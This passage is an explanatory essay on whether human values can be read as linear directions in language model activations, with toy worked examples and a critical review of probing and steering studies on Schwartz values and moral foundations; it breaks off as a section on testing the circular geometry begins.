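# Can human values be captured as a few linear directions in a language model?

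## What it means for a value to be a direction

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It turns a passage into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further into an instruction-tuned model that acts as an assistant. Anyone with a copy of a model can inspect the numbers it computes, and interpretability researchers do this to find out how the model gets from its input to its output.

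Part of that field deals with values. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how much people care about things such as security, tradition, fairness or loyalty, and they have drawn up short lists of basic values and moral concerns. Interpretability researchers have looked for counterparts to these items inside language models, and they report geometric directions that correspond to many of them. If human values could be captured by a handful of directions, an engineer could measure a model's values, increase or decrease them, and specify what an AI system should aim at in a dozen or so numbers. Whether the findings support such a strong claim depends on what "value", "direction" and "linear" mean, and researchers use each of these words in more than one way.

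### A model with three numbers

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The list has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Because layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, an early layer's result can remain available to later ones. To get one point per text, researchers often take the residual stream at the last token, when the model has processed everything before it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models.

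A direction in this space is an arrow of length one. Three dimensions are enough to show how researchers find such arrows and what they do with them. Suppose a model had only three numbers per activation, and suppose a researcher wanted a direction for benevolence. She collects two texts in which someone looks after another person and two about routine errands, and records these activations:

| Text | Activation | Projection onto v |
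|---|---|---|
| Sitting up with a sick neighbour | (4, 1, 3) | 5.00 |
| Driving a friend to the clinic | (2, 3, 3) | 4.33 |
| Renewing a library card | (1, 0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Waiting for a bus | (1, 2, 0) | 1.33 |

The average of the two caring texts is (3, 2, 3) and the average of the two errands is (1, 1, 1). The difference-of-means method subtracts the second from the first, which gives (2, 1, 2). That arrow has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so dividing by 3 gives the direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). To score a text, she projects its activation onto v by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. For the sick neighbour this is (4 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 2)/3 = 5. The scores in the last column of the table sort the four texts correctly.

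Steering changes the model's activations along the same direction. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) writes the step as h ← h + αv. While the model runs, the researcher adds α times the direction v to the activation h, and the remaining layers continue from the result. With α = 3, the bus text moves from (1, 2, 0) to (3, 3, 2), and its projection rises from 1.33 to 4.33. Adding 3v always raises the projection onto v by 3, so the researcher still has to check whether the text the model goes on to write becomes more caring. A small α may do nothing, and a large one can push the activation into regions that no ordinary text produces, where the output becomes incoherent.

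A second way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label, caring or not, from the activation. The classifier's weights give the direction, which can differ from the one the first method gives. In the table, the first number alone separates the classes (4 and 2 against 1 and 1), so a probe could learn the direction (1, 0, 0). Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity between v and (1, 0, 0) is 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees.

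Both directions classify all four texts correctly. A fifth text, a pharmacy's stock list, has the activation (0, 0, 7). Its projection onto v is 4.67, between those of the two caring texts, while its projection onto (1, 0, 0) is 0. The third number tracks medical vocabulary, and both caring texts happened to involve illness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even when a model represents a concept along a direction, the direction a researcher recovers from a limited set of contrasting texts may also capture other factors that occur with the concept in those texts.

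A direction depends on the contrasting set as much as on the target set. For care, Yu and colleagues subtract either texts about the other moral concerns or texts about breaches of convention. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts answers that are neutral about the value, most of which a language model generated. The "care" direction from the first procedure and the "benevolence: caring" direction from the second therefore measure different contrasts, despite their similar labels.

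A sparse autoencoder finds directions from the activations alone, without the labels that probes and differences of means require. It is a separate network that learns more directions than the space has dimensions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them at a time. In the toy model, it might rebuild (4, 1, 3) as 5 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). Each direction is called a feature, and 5 and 1 are the strengths at which these two features are active. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. To connect features with a moral concern, Yu and colleagues rank them by cosine similarity to the difference-of-means direction. In the example, the first feature scores 0.93 and the second 0.33, so the first would count as part of the "fingerprint" of benevolence.

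### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. Work on value directions needs only something like the weak form, but values must be among the features that lie along directions. Finding a direction for truthfulness, or for refusal of harmful requests, does not by itself show that loyalty has one.

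A second distinction is between representing features and reading them, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats as two parts of the hypothesis. Features are represented linearly if the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. They are linearly accessible if a linear operation, such as a projection, can recover each strength from the activation. Linear representation does not guarantee clean access. For example, suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, and a text contains the second feature at strength 2 and the first not at all. The projection onto the first direction is still 1, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half.

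Overlap of this kind is hard to avoid because a model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this crowding superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that even with linear access, the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but they fit because they share space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts lie in a plane. At most two of them can be perpendicular, so steering one must change at least one of the others. When steering one value also changes another, the two may therefore be related in meaning, or the model may just have stored them close together.

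The angle between two directions can change even when the model's output does not. Suppose an engineer stretched the first axis of a plane threefold and adjusted every later layer to keep the output exactly the same. The perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A probe would still work once its weights were rescaled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* describes a well-known member of this family, in which concepts that do not logically interfere are perpendicular only under a specially chosen measure of angle, the "causal inner product". A claim about the angle between two values therefore requires more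 than a claim that a value is readable, because it assumes that the researcher has measured angles in a meaningful way.

The success of a linear method does not show that a linear description is the best one. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers often cite the hypothesis as background for using linear probes or sparse autoencoders, but unless they also try nonlinear methods, they cannot rule out that those would have given stronger or more informative results.

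### Schwartz's circle

Most of the names for these directions come from two psychological theories. The older and more elaborate one is Shalom Schwartz's. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The values differ in their goals. The goal of stimulation is excitement, novelty and challenge, that of security is safety, harmony and stability, and that of benevolence is the welfare of people one is in frequent contact with.

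In Schwartz's theory, pursuing one value helps or hinders the pursuit of others. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone who seeks personal success will often neglect people who need help, but it is compatible with power because success strengthens social position. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, and the other between openness to change and conservation. Their four ends are the theory's higher-order groups.

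The circle of values need not be divided into ten. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary", and in a later paper he and two co-authors compared the circle to the continuum of colours. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values and tests them with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz and his colleagues leave researchers to choose among all 19 values, the original ten, the four groups, or a simple division into growth and protection.

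| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power through dominance, power through resources, face (on the border with conservation) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
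| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Dependability, caring, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |

Research on language mostly uses a list of 20 values. It adds objectivity, the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view of the world, and places it between tolerance and self-direction in thought. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) uses this list to label 9,324 arguments from sources including Indian debate websites, a European Union consultation platform and a collection of Islamic religious texts. Three crowdworkers judged each argument against 54 specific values, which the dataset groups into the 20 categories. Many arguments express more than one value, so directions built from these texts also mix values. For example, a defence of economic sanctions because they provide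 security and fair treatment counts under both societal security and universal concern.

The circle appeals to researchers who study activations because it predicts the angles between value directions. Abootorabi and colleagues space the 20 values evenly, 18 degrees apart, and use the cosine of the angle between two values as the predicted similarity of their directions. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and values ten steps apart, such as self-direction in thought and tradition, −1. The even spacing is their simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues note that distances around the circle may be unequal. If a model's 20 value directions matched this prediction exactly, they would all lie in one plane, and two numbers per text would determine all 20 scores.

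Schwartz's respondents read short portraits of people and rated how similar each was to themselves, and his circle describes how the resulting value priorities correlate across respondents. A projection measures a different kind of quantity, which is how strongly a text evokes a value in a model. It is a hypothesis that projections will show the same circular pattern, and the extraction method does not guarantee it.

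### Moral foundations

Schwartz's list covers motives in general, including some, like hedonism and stimulation, that few people would call moral. Moral Foundations Theory is about moral judgement. According to the theory, people in all cultures have a few kinds of quick moral intuition available to them, and each culture builds its own morality on these. The original version had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, and purity (sometimes called sanctity). Care and fairness form the individualizing group, because they protect individuals, and the other three form the binding group, because they hold communities together.

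In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to revise the list. They split fairness into wanting everyone to have roughly the same income and wanting people who work harder to end up with more. These two attitudes correlated only weakly, at 0.21 on average across 19 of the populations.

| Foundation | What the intuitions concern | Group |
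|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to others | Individualizing |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Individualizing |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | Unsettled |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Binding |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions | Binding |
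| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Binding |

Researchers disagree about where proportionality belongs in the grouping. Abootorabi and colleagues count it as binding, while *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes it as a bridge between liberal and conservative moral outlooks. Atari and colleagues found that the grouping itself may depend on culture. Studies of language models also use different versions of the theory. Yu and colleagues look for the original five foundations, while Abootorabi and colleagues look for the revised six.

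Moral Foundations Theory predicts much less about geometry than Schwartz's theory does. It has no circle or opposite pairs. It predicts only that directions within a group should resemble each other more than directions from different groups, so a model could satisfy it in many ways.

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, but some psychologists argue that it all reduces to perceived harm. Yu and colleagues hope to contribute to this debate by checking whether a model trained on human writing represents the foundations along separate directions or along a single one. The result would be evidence about how people write about morality, but weaker evidence about how they judge, because two concerns that rest on one psychological mechanism can still have separate vocabularies.

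### Three meanings of "linear"

When people claim that values are linear in a language model, "linear" can describe a way of reading an activation, the shape of a representation, or a way of combining values. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

A linear readout is the projection from the toy example. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get one number. Benevolence is linear in this sense if some fixed set of weights gives a number that tracks benevolence.

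If a model's representation of loyalty is straight, the activation moves along a line as loyalty goes from mild to firm to fanatical, and doubling the loyalty doubles the displacement. Representations can also be curved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that models tracking a count to break lines of text place its values along a rippling curve, which is one-dimensional but winds through several dimensions of the activation space. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examines how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution, describes a curved arrangement in which the best probe direction rotates as the mean changes, so reading it takes at least two directions.

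A linear probe can partly succeed on a curved representation. Several studies have found the months of the year arranged in a ring. Projecting that ring onto the line from January to July separates winter from summer but gives April and October the same number. A probe tested only on January and July would look perfect. Researchers dispute whether such a ring counts against linear representation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that rings can emerge when a network compresses and rebuilds features that are each one-dimensional and linear, and it notes that researchers have not agreed on the correct formulation of the linear representation hypothesis. Schwartz's circle concerns the angles between many directions, each of which can be straight, so it is not an example of curved geometry.

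The remaining sense is additive evaluation, an idea from ethics and decision theory as much as from interpretability. A judgement is additive if one can reach it by scoring each value separately, multiplying each score by a fixed weight, and summing the results. A given benevolence score then adds the same amount to the total regardless of the scores on honesty or fairness.

Even if a projection onto one direction predicts a model's moral verdicts, it does not follow that the model reaches them by adding up considerations. The projection is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the model may have computed those entries in any way.

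For example, let p be 1 if someone punishes a person and 0 if not, and let g be 1 if that person is guilty and 0 if innocent. Suppose the verdict is +1 for punishing the guilty or leaving the innocent alone, and −1 for punishing the innocent or letting the guilty go. No additive rule, meaning one of the form a × p + b × g + c, gives these verdicts. Under any such rule, the verdicts for (p, g) = (1, 1) and (0, 0) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the verdicts for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to −2.

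A neural network computes these verdicts without difficulty. Its layers contain nonlinear steps, a common one being to replace every negative number by zero. One unit computes p − g and another g − p, both with negatives set to zero, and the sum of the two is 1 exactly when p and g differ. The verdict is 1 minus twice that sum. If the layer writes this result into the third entry of the activation, the four cases become:

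| Case | Activation (p, g, verdict) | Projection onto (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the guilty | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Punish the innocent | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Let the guilty go | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| Leave the innocent alone | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The evaluation is as far from additive as it could be, but a probe on this layer still finds a direction that predicts every verdict correctly, because all of the interaction happens before the readout.

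Suppose each value has its own direction v₁, v₂, …, and the evaluation adds the projections onto them with fixed weights w₁, w₂, …. The total then equals the projection onto the single vector w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, multiplied by that vector's length, so an additive evaluation over linear values always gives one direction for "good overall". We should therefore expect to find such a direction if the evaluation is additive, but the punishment case shows that a strongly interactive evaluation can produce one too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the values separately and together and check whether their effects add up.

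### Knowing about values and having them

To predict human writing, a model has to predict sermons, advertisements, confessions and the lines of villains. It cannot continue a miser's monologue well unless its activations distinguish greed from generosity. A direction for generosity may therefore reflect knowledge about human values, in the limited sense that the model represents which values a text expresses. The direction may also influence the model's own preferences, meaning whatever makes its choices consistently favour some outcomes over others. A model can have the knowledge without the matching preference, just as a con artist can understand trust without being trustworthy.

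Yu and colleagues come close to this distinction when they ask whether a model has internalised a structured moral framework or engages only in "moral mimicry", meaning that it matches linguistic patterns superficially, without a stable conceptual organisation. They take structured directions, and the effects of steering along them, as evidence against mimicry. This is fair evidence against shallow mimicry, but a good mimic would need structured concepts too. To write convincing lines for a loyal soldier and for a traitor, a model has to represent loyalty in an orderly way and use that representation in writing, so steering along it would change the output. A model with moral preferences of its own and a model that has none but portrays characters well should therefore both produce these results.

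The difficulty is greater with instruction-tuned models, because the assistant is also a role. The character a model plays in a given context is usually called a persona, and the default assistant is one of many personas that the same network can produce. Yu and colleagues review earlier work which found that models endorse abstract principles but do not follow them when judging concrete cases, and that they fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Preferences would show in choices that stay the same when the asker, the wording and the persona change, especially when nobody has raised the subject of values. Most value directions come from labelled arguments and moral vignettes, which do not test for this.

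### Six claims

The statement that a few linear directions in a language model capture human values contains at least six claims, and the evidence may be good for one and poor for another.

1. Values are readable. Some fixed direction yields a number that tracks a given value in texts the researcher did not use to find it, and it tracks the value itself, where the direction v in the toy example was partly tracking medical vocabulary.
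2. The directions stand in the relations that psychology predicts. For Schwartz's values this means a circle with the right neighbours and opposites, for moral foundations two families.
3. The model acts on them. Changing the activation along the direction changes what the model chooses, beyond changing what it writes about.
4. They are stable. A direction found in one kind of text, language or persona means the same in another, as it should if values are goals that hold across situations.
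5. They are additive. The model's overall judgement, or a sound human one, equals a weighted sum of separate value scores, without interactions like the one between punishment and guilt.
6. A few of them are sufficient. Once the scores on a short list are known, nothing of importance about what people value remains to be specified, so that a system aimed at those scores alone would do what people want.

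## Whether values can be read off a model's activations

Readability is the weakest of the six claims, and most of the others depend on it. If no fixed direction tracks loyalty in unfamiliar text, it makes little sense to ask what angle a loyalty direction forms with an authority direction, or what happens when a model's activations are shifted along it. Researchers have tested readability for moral foundations, a list of ten everyday values and the main theories of ethics. Scores range from just above chance to perfect, and much of that variation comes from differences in the testing methods.

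### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues built their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. To build them, they used a little over 200 one-sentence vignettes per foundation, in which an observer sees someone do something wrong, such as whispering insults about a woman boarding a bus. GPT-5 mini wrote most of these vignettes, modeled on a published set, and human experts reviewed them. Additional vignettes about breaches of convention that are not moral wrongs served as the contrast.

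The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that they had not used to build them. Human annotators had labelled the posts by moral foundation, and the researchers kept only those with a single, confident label. For each model and foundation, they compared the projections of posts labelled with that foundation to those of baseline posts. Their main measure was the standardised Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one group's projections would have to move to match the distribution of the other's, in units of the spread within the groups. The distance was between 0.16 and 0.71 for all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations.

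They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is easier to interpret. For authority, it is the probability that a random post labelled "authority" has a higher projection than a random baseline post, so a useless direction scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Every combination exceeds 0.55. The median across the base models is 0.611 for authority, the most readable foundation, and 0.562 for loyalty, the least readable. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averages 0.661 across the five foundations.

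If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the distances would translate as follows.

| Distance | Where it occurs | AUC | Best possible accuracy with equal groups | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Loyalty, median | 0.57 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.39 | Authority, median | 0.61 | 58% | 85% |
| 0.71 | Sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest value | 0.69 | 64% | 72% |
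| 2.00 | For comparison | 0.92 | 84% | 32% |

Yu and colleagues describe the foundations in their introduction as "highly separable linear axes", but "highly" is too strong. Someone who used the authority direction to sort a balanced set of posts would get about 58% right, compared with 50% by chance.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation, because for each combination the researchers report the layer at which these same posts separate most, after excluding layers where the baseline posts scored higher. With dozens of layers to choose from, a direction that carried no information would still appear to separate the posts correctly at some of them by chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline posts score higher at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, compared with only 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

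The test is hard because a direction derived from tidy sentences of about 13 words has to work on Reddit posts whose writers digress, joke and quote each other, and because human labels for such posts are noisy. A classifier trained on Reddit posts might extract much more from the same activations, so the AUC is a poor estimate of how much a model represents about authority. It is a better estimate of how well a direction derived from short, tidy sentences works on ordinary writing, which an engineer would need to know to monitor values.

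Such an engineer would also need directions that distinguish one foundation from another. When Yu and colleagues compared posts about loyalty with posts about authority, the distance was between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models, base and instruction-tuned. Under the bell-curve assumption, even a distance of 0.27 gives an AUC of only 0.58. Sanctity is easier to distinguish from authority, with a distance of 0.82 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

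### Perfect scores from 64 sentences

Linear probes have produced much better results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested three base models of modest size on six foundations, the original five plus liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation from hand-written examples. One sentence in each pair expresses the moral concern, and the other is neutral but similar in length, syntax and topic. At every layer, a probe for each foundation is trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reach 100% accuracy on the test pairs at their best layer, and none falls below 87.5% at any layer.

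This model's activations have 2,048 entries, so a linear probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry and a constant. The probe is trained on only 64 sentences. With far more adjustable numbers than sentences, it can fit any labels, so a perfect score on the training sentences is worthless as evidence.

The toy model with three numbers per activation shows why. Suppose the researcher ignores benevolence and labels her four texts by tossing a coin. The sick neighbour and the bus stop come up heads (+1), the drive to the clinic and the library card tails (−1). She looks for weights w and a constant b such that w · x + b equals the label for every activation x. The weights (1, 0, −1) with b = 0 do it exactly:

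| Text | Activation | Coin | First number minus third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting up with a sick neighbour | (4, 1, 3) | +1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Driving a friend to the clinic | (2, 3, 3) | −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Renewing a library card | (1, 0, 2) | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Waiting for a bus | (1, 2, 0) | +1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

She has found a "coin direction" that matches the label of every text but means nothing. She could have found one for any labels, as long as the four points do not all lie in one plane, because the four texts give four equations in four unknowns (three weights and a constant). Two dimensions would not have been enough for every set of labels, as the four cases of punishing or sparing the guilty or innocent showed.

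Fitting a linear probe to 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions means solving 64 equations with 2,049 unknowns. Unless the points are specially arranged, infinitely many probes fit each of the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of the sentences perfectly. Training selects one of these probes, and only testing it on sentences left out of training can show whether it found a real pattern.

Eight unseen pairs make only 16 sentences. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.794 would get all 16 right with probability 0.794¹⁶, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 0.79. Reblitz-Richardson gives the same bound and treats the scores as a sign that decoding is easy, not as precise estimates.

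Reporting only the best of 16 layers adds to the uncertainty. If a probe's true accuracy were 90% at every layer and its errors at different layers were independent, it would have a 96% chance of a perfect score on at least one layer. In practice, neighbouring layers share errors, which lowers that chance. Picking the best layer cannot easily explain the authority probe's result, because that probe scores 100% at all 16 layers.

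The study also includes two controls. In one, Reblitz-Richardson applied the same procedure to the network before any training, and average accuracy was 0.51. It rose to 0.73 after 1,000 training steps and 0.97 after 5,000. The probe's flexibility therefore cannot explain the result, and the language model must have learned something that the probe uses. The other control replaces the moral foundations with six ordinary properties of text, including tense, grammatical number and topic. Probes for all six also reach 100%. The procedure apparently gives perfect scores for many properties that a trained model represents, so a perfect score does not show that morality is special.

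Each of these probes separates sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences, so the care probe doesn't have to distinguish care from fairness. It could score perfectly by detecting moral content in general, or just emotion, since moral sentences are often emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson leaves a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences for later work.

Differences between the test texts may explain the gap between these probes and the Reddit results. The directions from Reblitz-Richardson carry over to a new style of text. In short narratives of moral dilemmas, the moral text scores higher along them than its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. But this test also compares each text with a matched partner, and the same language model wrote both collections. Reddit posts differ from one another in subject, length, tone and author, and those differences can hide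 a small moral signal.

### Words that give the answer away

A probe can also succeed by recognising vocabulary. Sentences about loyalty often contain words like "betray" or "traitor", so a program that counted such words would find many of these sentences without a language model. The control with an untrained network does not rule this out, because training brings words of similar meaning close together in activation space. A probe that has learned from "hurt" can therefore respond to "wounded" and still be recognising vocabulary.

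Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, compared a probe with methods that use only a question's words. The study concerns two ways of framing a moral question, asking whether an action is acceptable given a social rule or whether it is acceptable given its outcomes. Two of the word-based methods learn from weighted counts, one of single words and the other of word pairs, and a third searches for hand-picked keywords. Shi tested all the methods on questions built from the same templates as the training data, and then on 32 questions written by hand in new wording.

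| Method | Same templates | Fresh wording | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |
| Single-word counts | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
| Word-pair counts | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |

The probe's score drops from perfect to 19 out of 32, and coin flips would score at least that high about 19% of the time. The keyword list scores 24, which coin flips would reach less than 0.5% of the time. Shi concludes that the probe generalises somewhat beyond the word statistics of its training templates, citing its advantage of 0.156 over the word-pair method. But the probe beats the single-word method by only three questions, which is too little to support even this modest conclusion.

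A second test in the same study suggests that the probe relied on a question's opening words to detect its framing. Shi trained the probe on three sources of scenarios and tested it on a fourth, rotating through all four. Accuracy was 0.9 or higher for three of them and 0.517 for the last, in which questions of both kinds open with nearly the same words. The probe failed on that source even though its direction was still close to the one learned from all the data, with a cosine similarity of 0.835.

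Shi's results show that a probe can score perfectly on unseen items yet perform near chance once those items are reworded. That probe detected how a question was framed, which is not a value, and a probe for care may well be more robust. But the foundation study could have the same weakness, because its unseen pairs came from the same generator as its training pairs. Yu and colleagues checked their vignettes for differences in length and sentiment, and Reblitz-Richardson matched sentences for length, syntax and topic. Neither compares the main results with a keyword score, so it is hard to say how much of their success a word list could have matched.

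### From definitions to stories

To check that a probe detects more than the vocabulary associated with a value, researchers can train it on general statements about the value and test it on stories in which someone acts on that value. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BACH-V* with six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They cite Schwartz but use their own ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Curiosity and equality fit under Schwartz's self-direction and universalism, respectively, but satiety and rest have no obvious place in his theory. The results therefore bear on whether abstract value concepts can be read from a model's activations, and only indirectly on Schwartz's list.

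For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. Each value's probe learned to predict these ratings from the activation at each token. Zhang and colleagues then averaged the probes' predictions over three kinds of text: explanations the probes had not seen, descriptions of concrete events, and passages in which a model reasons about values in a situation. In all six models and all three kinds of text, probes tended to give higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine. For the event descriptions, the scores also correlated with relevance ratings from three more advanced models.

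This test is harder than Shi's in-template one because a definition of curiosity and a story about it share little phrasing. In one of the paper's examples, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found hidden in an attic, and the word "curiosity" never appears. A probe that responds to such stories is detecting more than the word itself.

Some of the example stories, however, contain the name of the value being tested. The sentences about a value also had to contain its name, so the probes could have learned to detect the name instead of the value. One story describes a scientist sustained "not by courage, but by a towering, unshakeable ego". Another describes a power grid during a brownout as "a system under stress, not a system at rest". A probe that had learned only the words "courage" and "rest" would respond to both, even though courage is not what sustains the scientist and the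 power grid has nothing to do with rest as a value. The third kind of text is even more likely to name values, because it comes from prompting the model to analyse a story from the perspective of human values. Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect by separately scoring the stories that never mention the value.

### Moving a probe to another model

If different models represented values in the same way, a probe trained on one might work on another. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this with ethical theories in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, according to how much the step drew on each. Linear probes then predicted this division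 from the activation at the end of the step.

The researchers measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted division matches the actual one. A useful probe should at least have lower error than a forecast that always gives the average division for that step, whatever the activations are.

| Forecast | Error for Llama | Error for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Equal points for all five theories | 0.199 | 0.189 |
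| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Average division for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |

Probes trained and tested on the same model predict values moderately better than the average does. A probe transferred to another model does worse than a forecast that ignores the activations, even at the best of all 81 layers. Huang and colleagues infer that the parts of the representation specific to each model dominate.

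That inference is too strong. Both models have 8,192 entries per activation, but nothing in training makes the 500th entry of one correspond to the 500th entry of the other. If someone shuffled the order of Llama's entries and rearranged its weights to match, the output would stay the same, as with the engineer's stretched axis, but a probe from the original would fail. To learn whether two models share a representation, a researcher first has to align their activation spaces, for instance by fitting a map between them on texts unrelated to ethics, and the study describes no such step. The study does still show that a laboratory cannot take the coordinates of a value direction published for one model and use them unchanged in another.

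### What a successful probe establishes

Together, the controls are reasonable evidence that language models contain value-related information that a weighted sum of their activations can extract. Training the language model creates this information, which is already present in base models.

A probe for a value can succeed even if the model's activations are not organised around that value. Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B with a clustering program that had no access to the foundation labels. The best layer scored 0.032, on a scale where 1 means the clusters match the foundations and 0 means they are unrelated. The probes found distinctions that account for little of the variation in activations between moral sentences.

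A probe also doesn't identify a unique direction for care in the model. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 published vignettes and compared them with the originals. The cosine similarity between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the agreement is greater than chance. But the similarity for care was only 0.19, which means the two directions are 79 degrees apart. Part of this difference must come from having only five vignettes per foundation.

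The most important limit is that a researcher fits a probe from outside the model, and nothing in the fitting requires any later layer to use the direction it finds. A linguist can often guess a writer's first language from small errors in their English, although those errors don't affect what the writer wants to say. Similarly, a probe could detect information about values that has no effect on the model's choices.

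The first of the six claims was that a direction tracks a value in new texts and that it tracks the value itself. The evidence for the first part is strong for matched sentences and weak for ordinary posts. The second part remains open, but a better test could help settle it. The test would fix the layer in advance and use texts by human writers. It would include loyal acts described without the vocabulary of loyalty, and sentences that use that vocabulary in other senses, such as ones about loyalty cards or faces that betray no emotion. It would also include enough texts about authority to show whether the loyalty direction distinguishes loyalty from authority.

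## Whether the directions relate to one another as the theories predict

A researcher who fits a probe for loyalty chooses its weights so that they sort texts about loyalty, so some success is likely. The angle between the loyalty and authority directions is a harder test, because the researcher fits each direction without reference to the other. A psychological theory that predicts this angle can easily be wrong. Schwartz's theory arranges 20 values in a circle and so predicts an angle for each of the 190 pairs.

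### Twenty values on a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran this test with 26,428 items. Each item has a question, an answer that expresses one of the 20 values, and an answer neutral about that value. Nearly all the items come from the labelled arguments of the Touché dataset, and the rest come from psychological questionnaires. For each value, they drew 200 items and used seven methods to find a direction.

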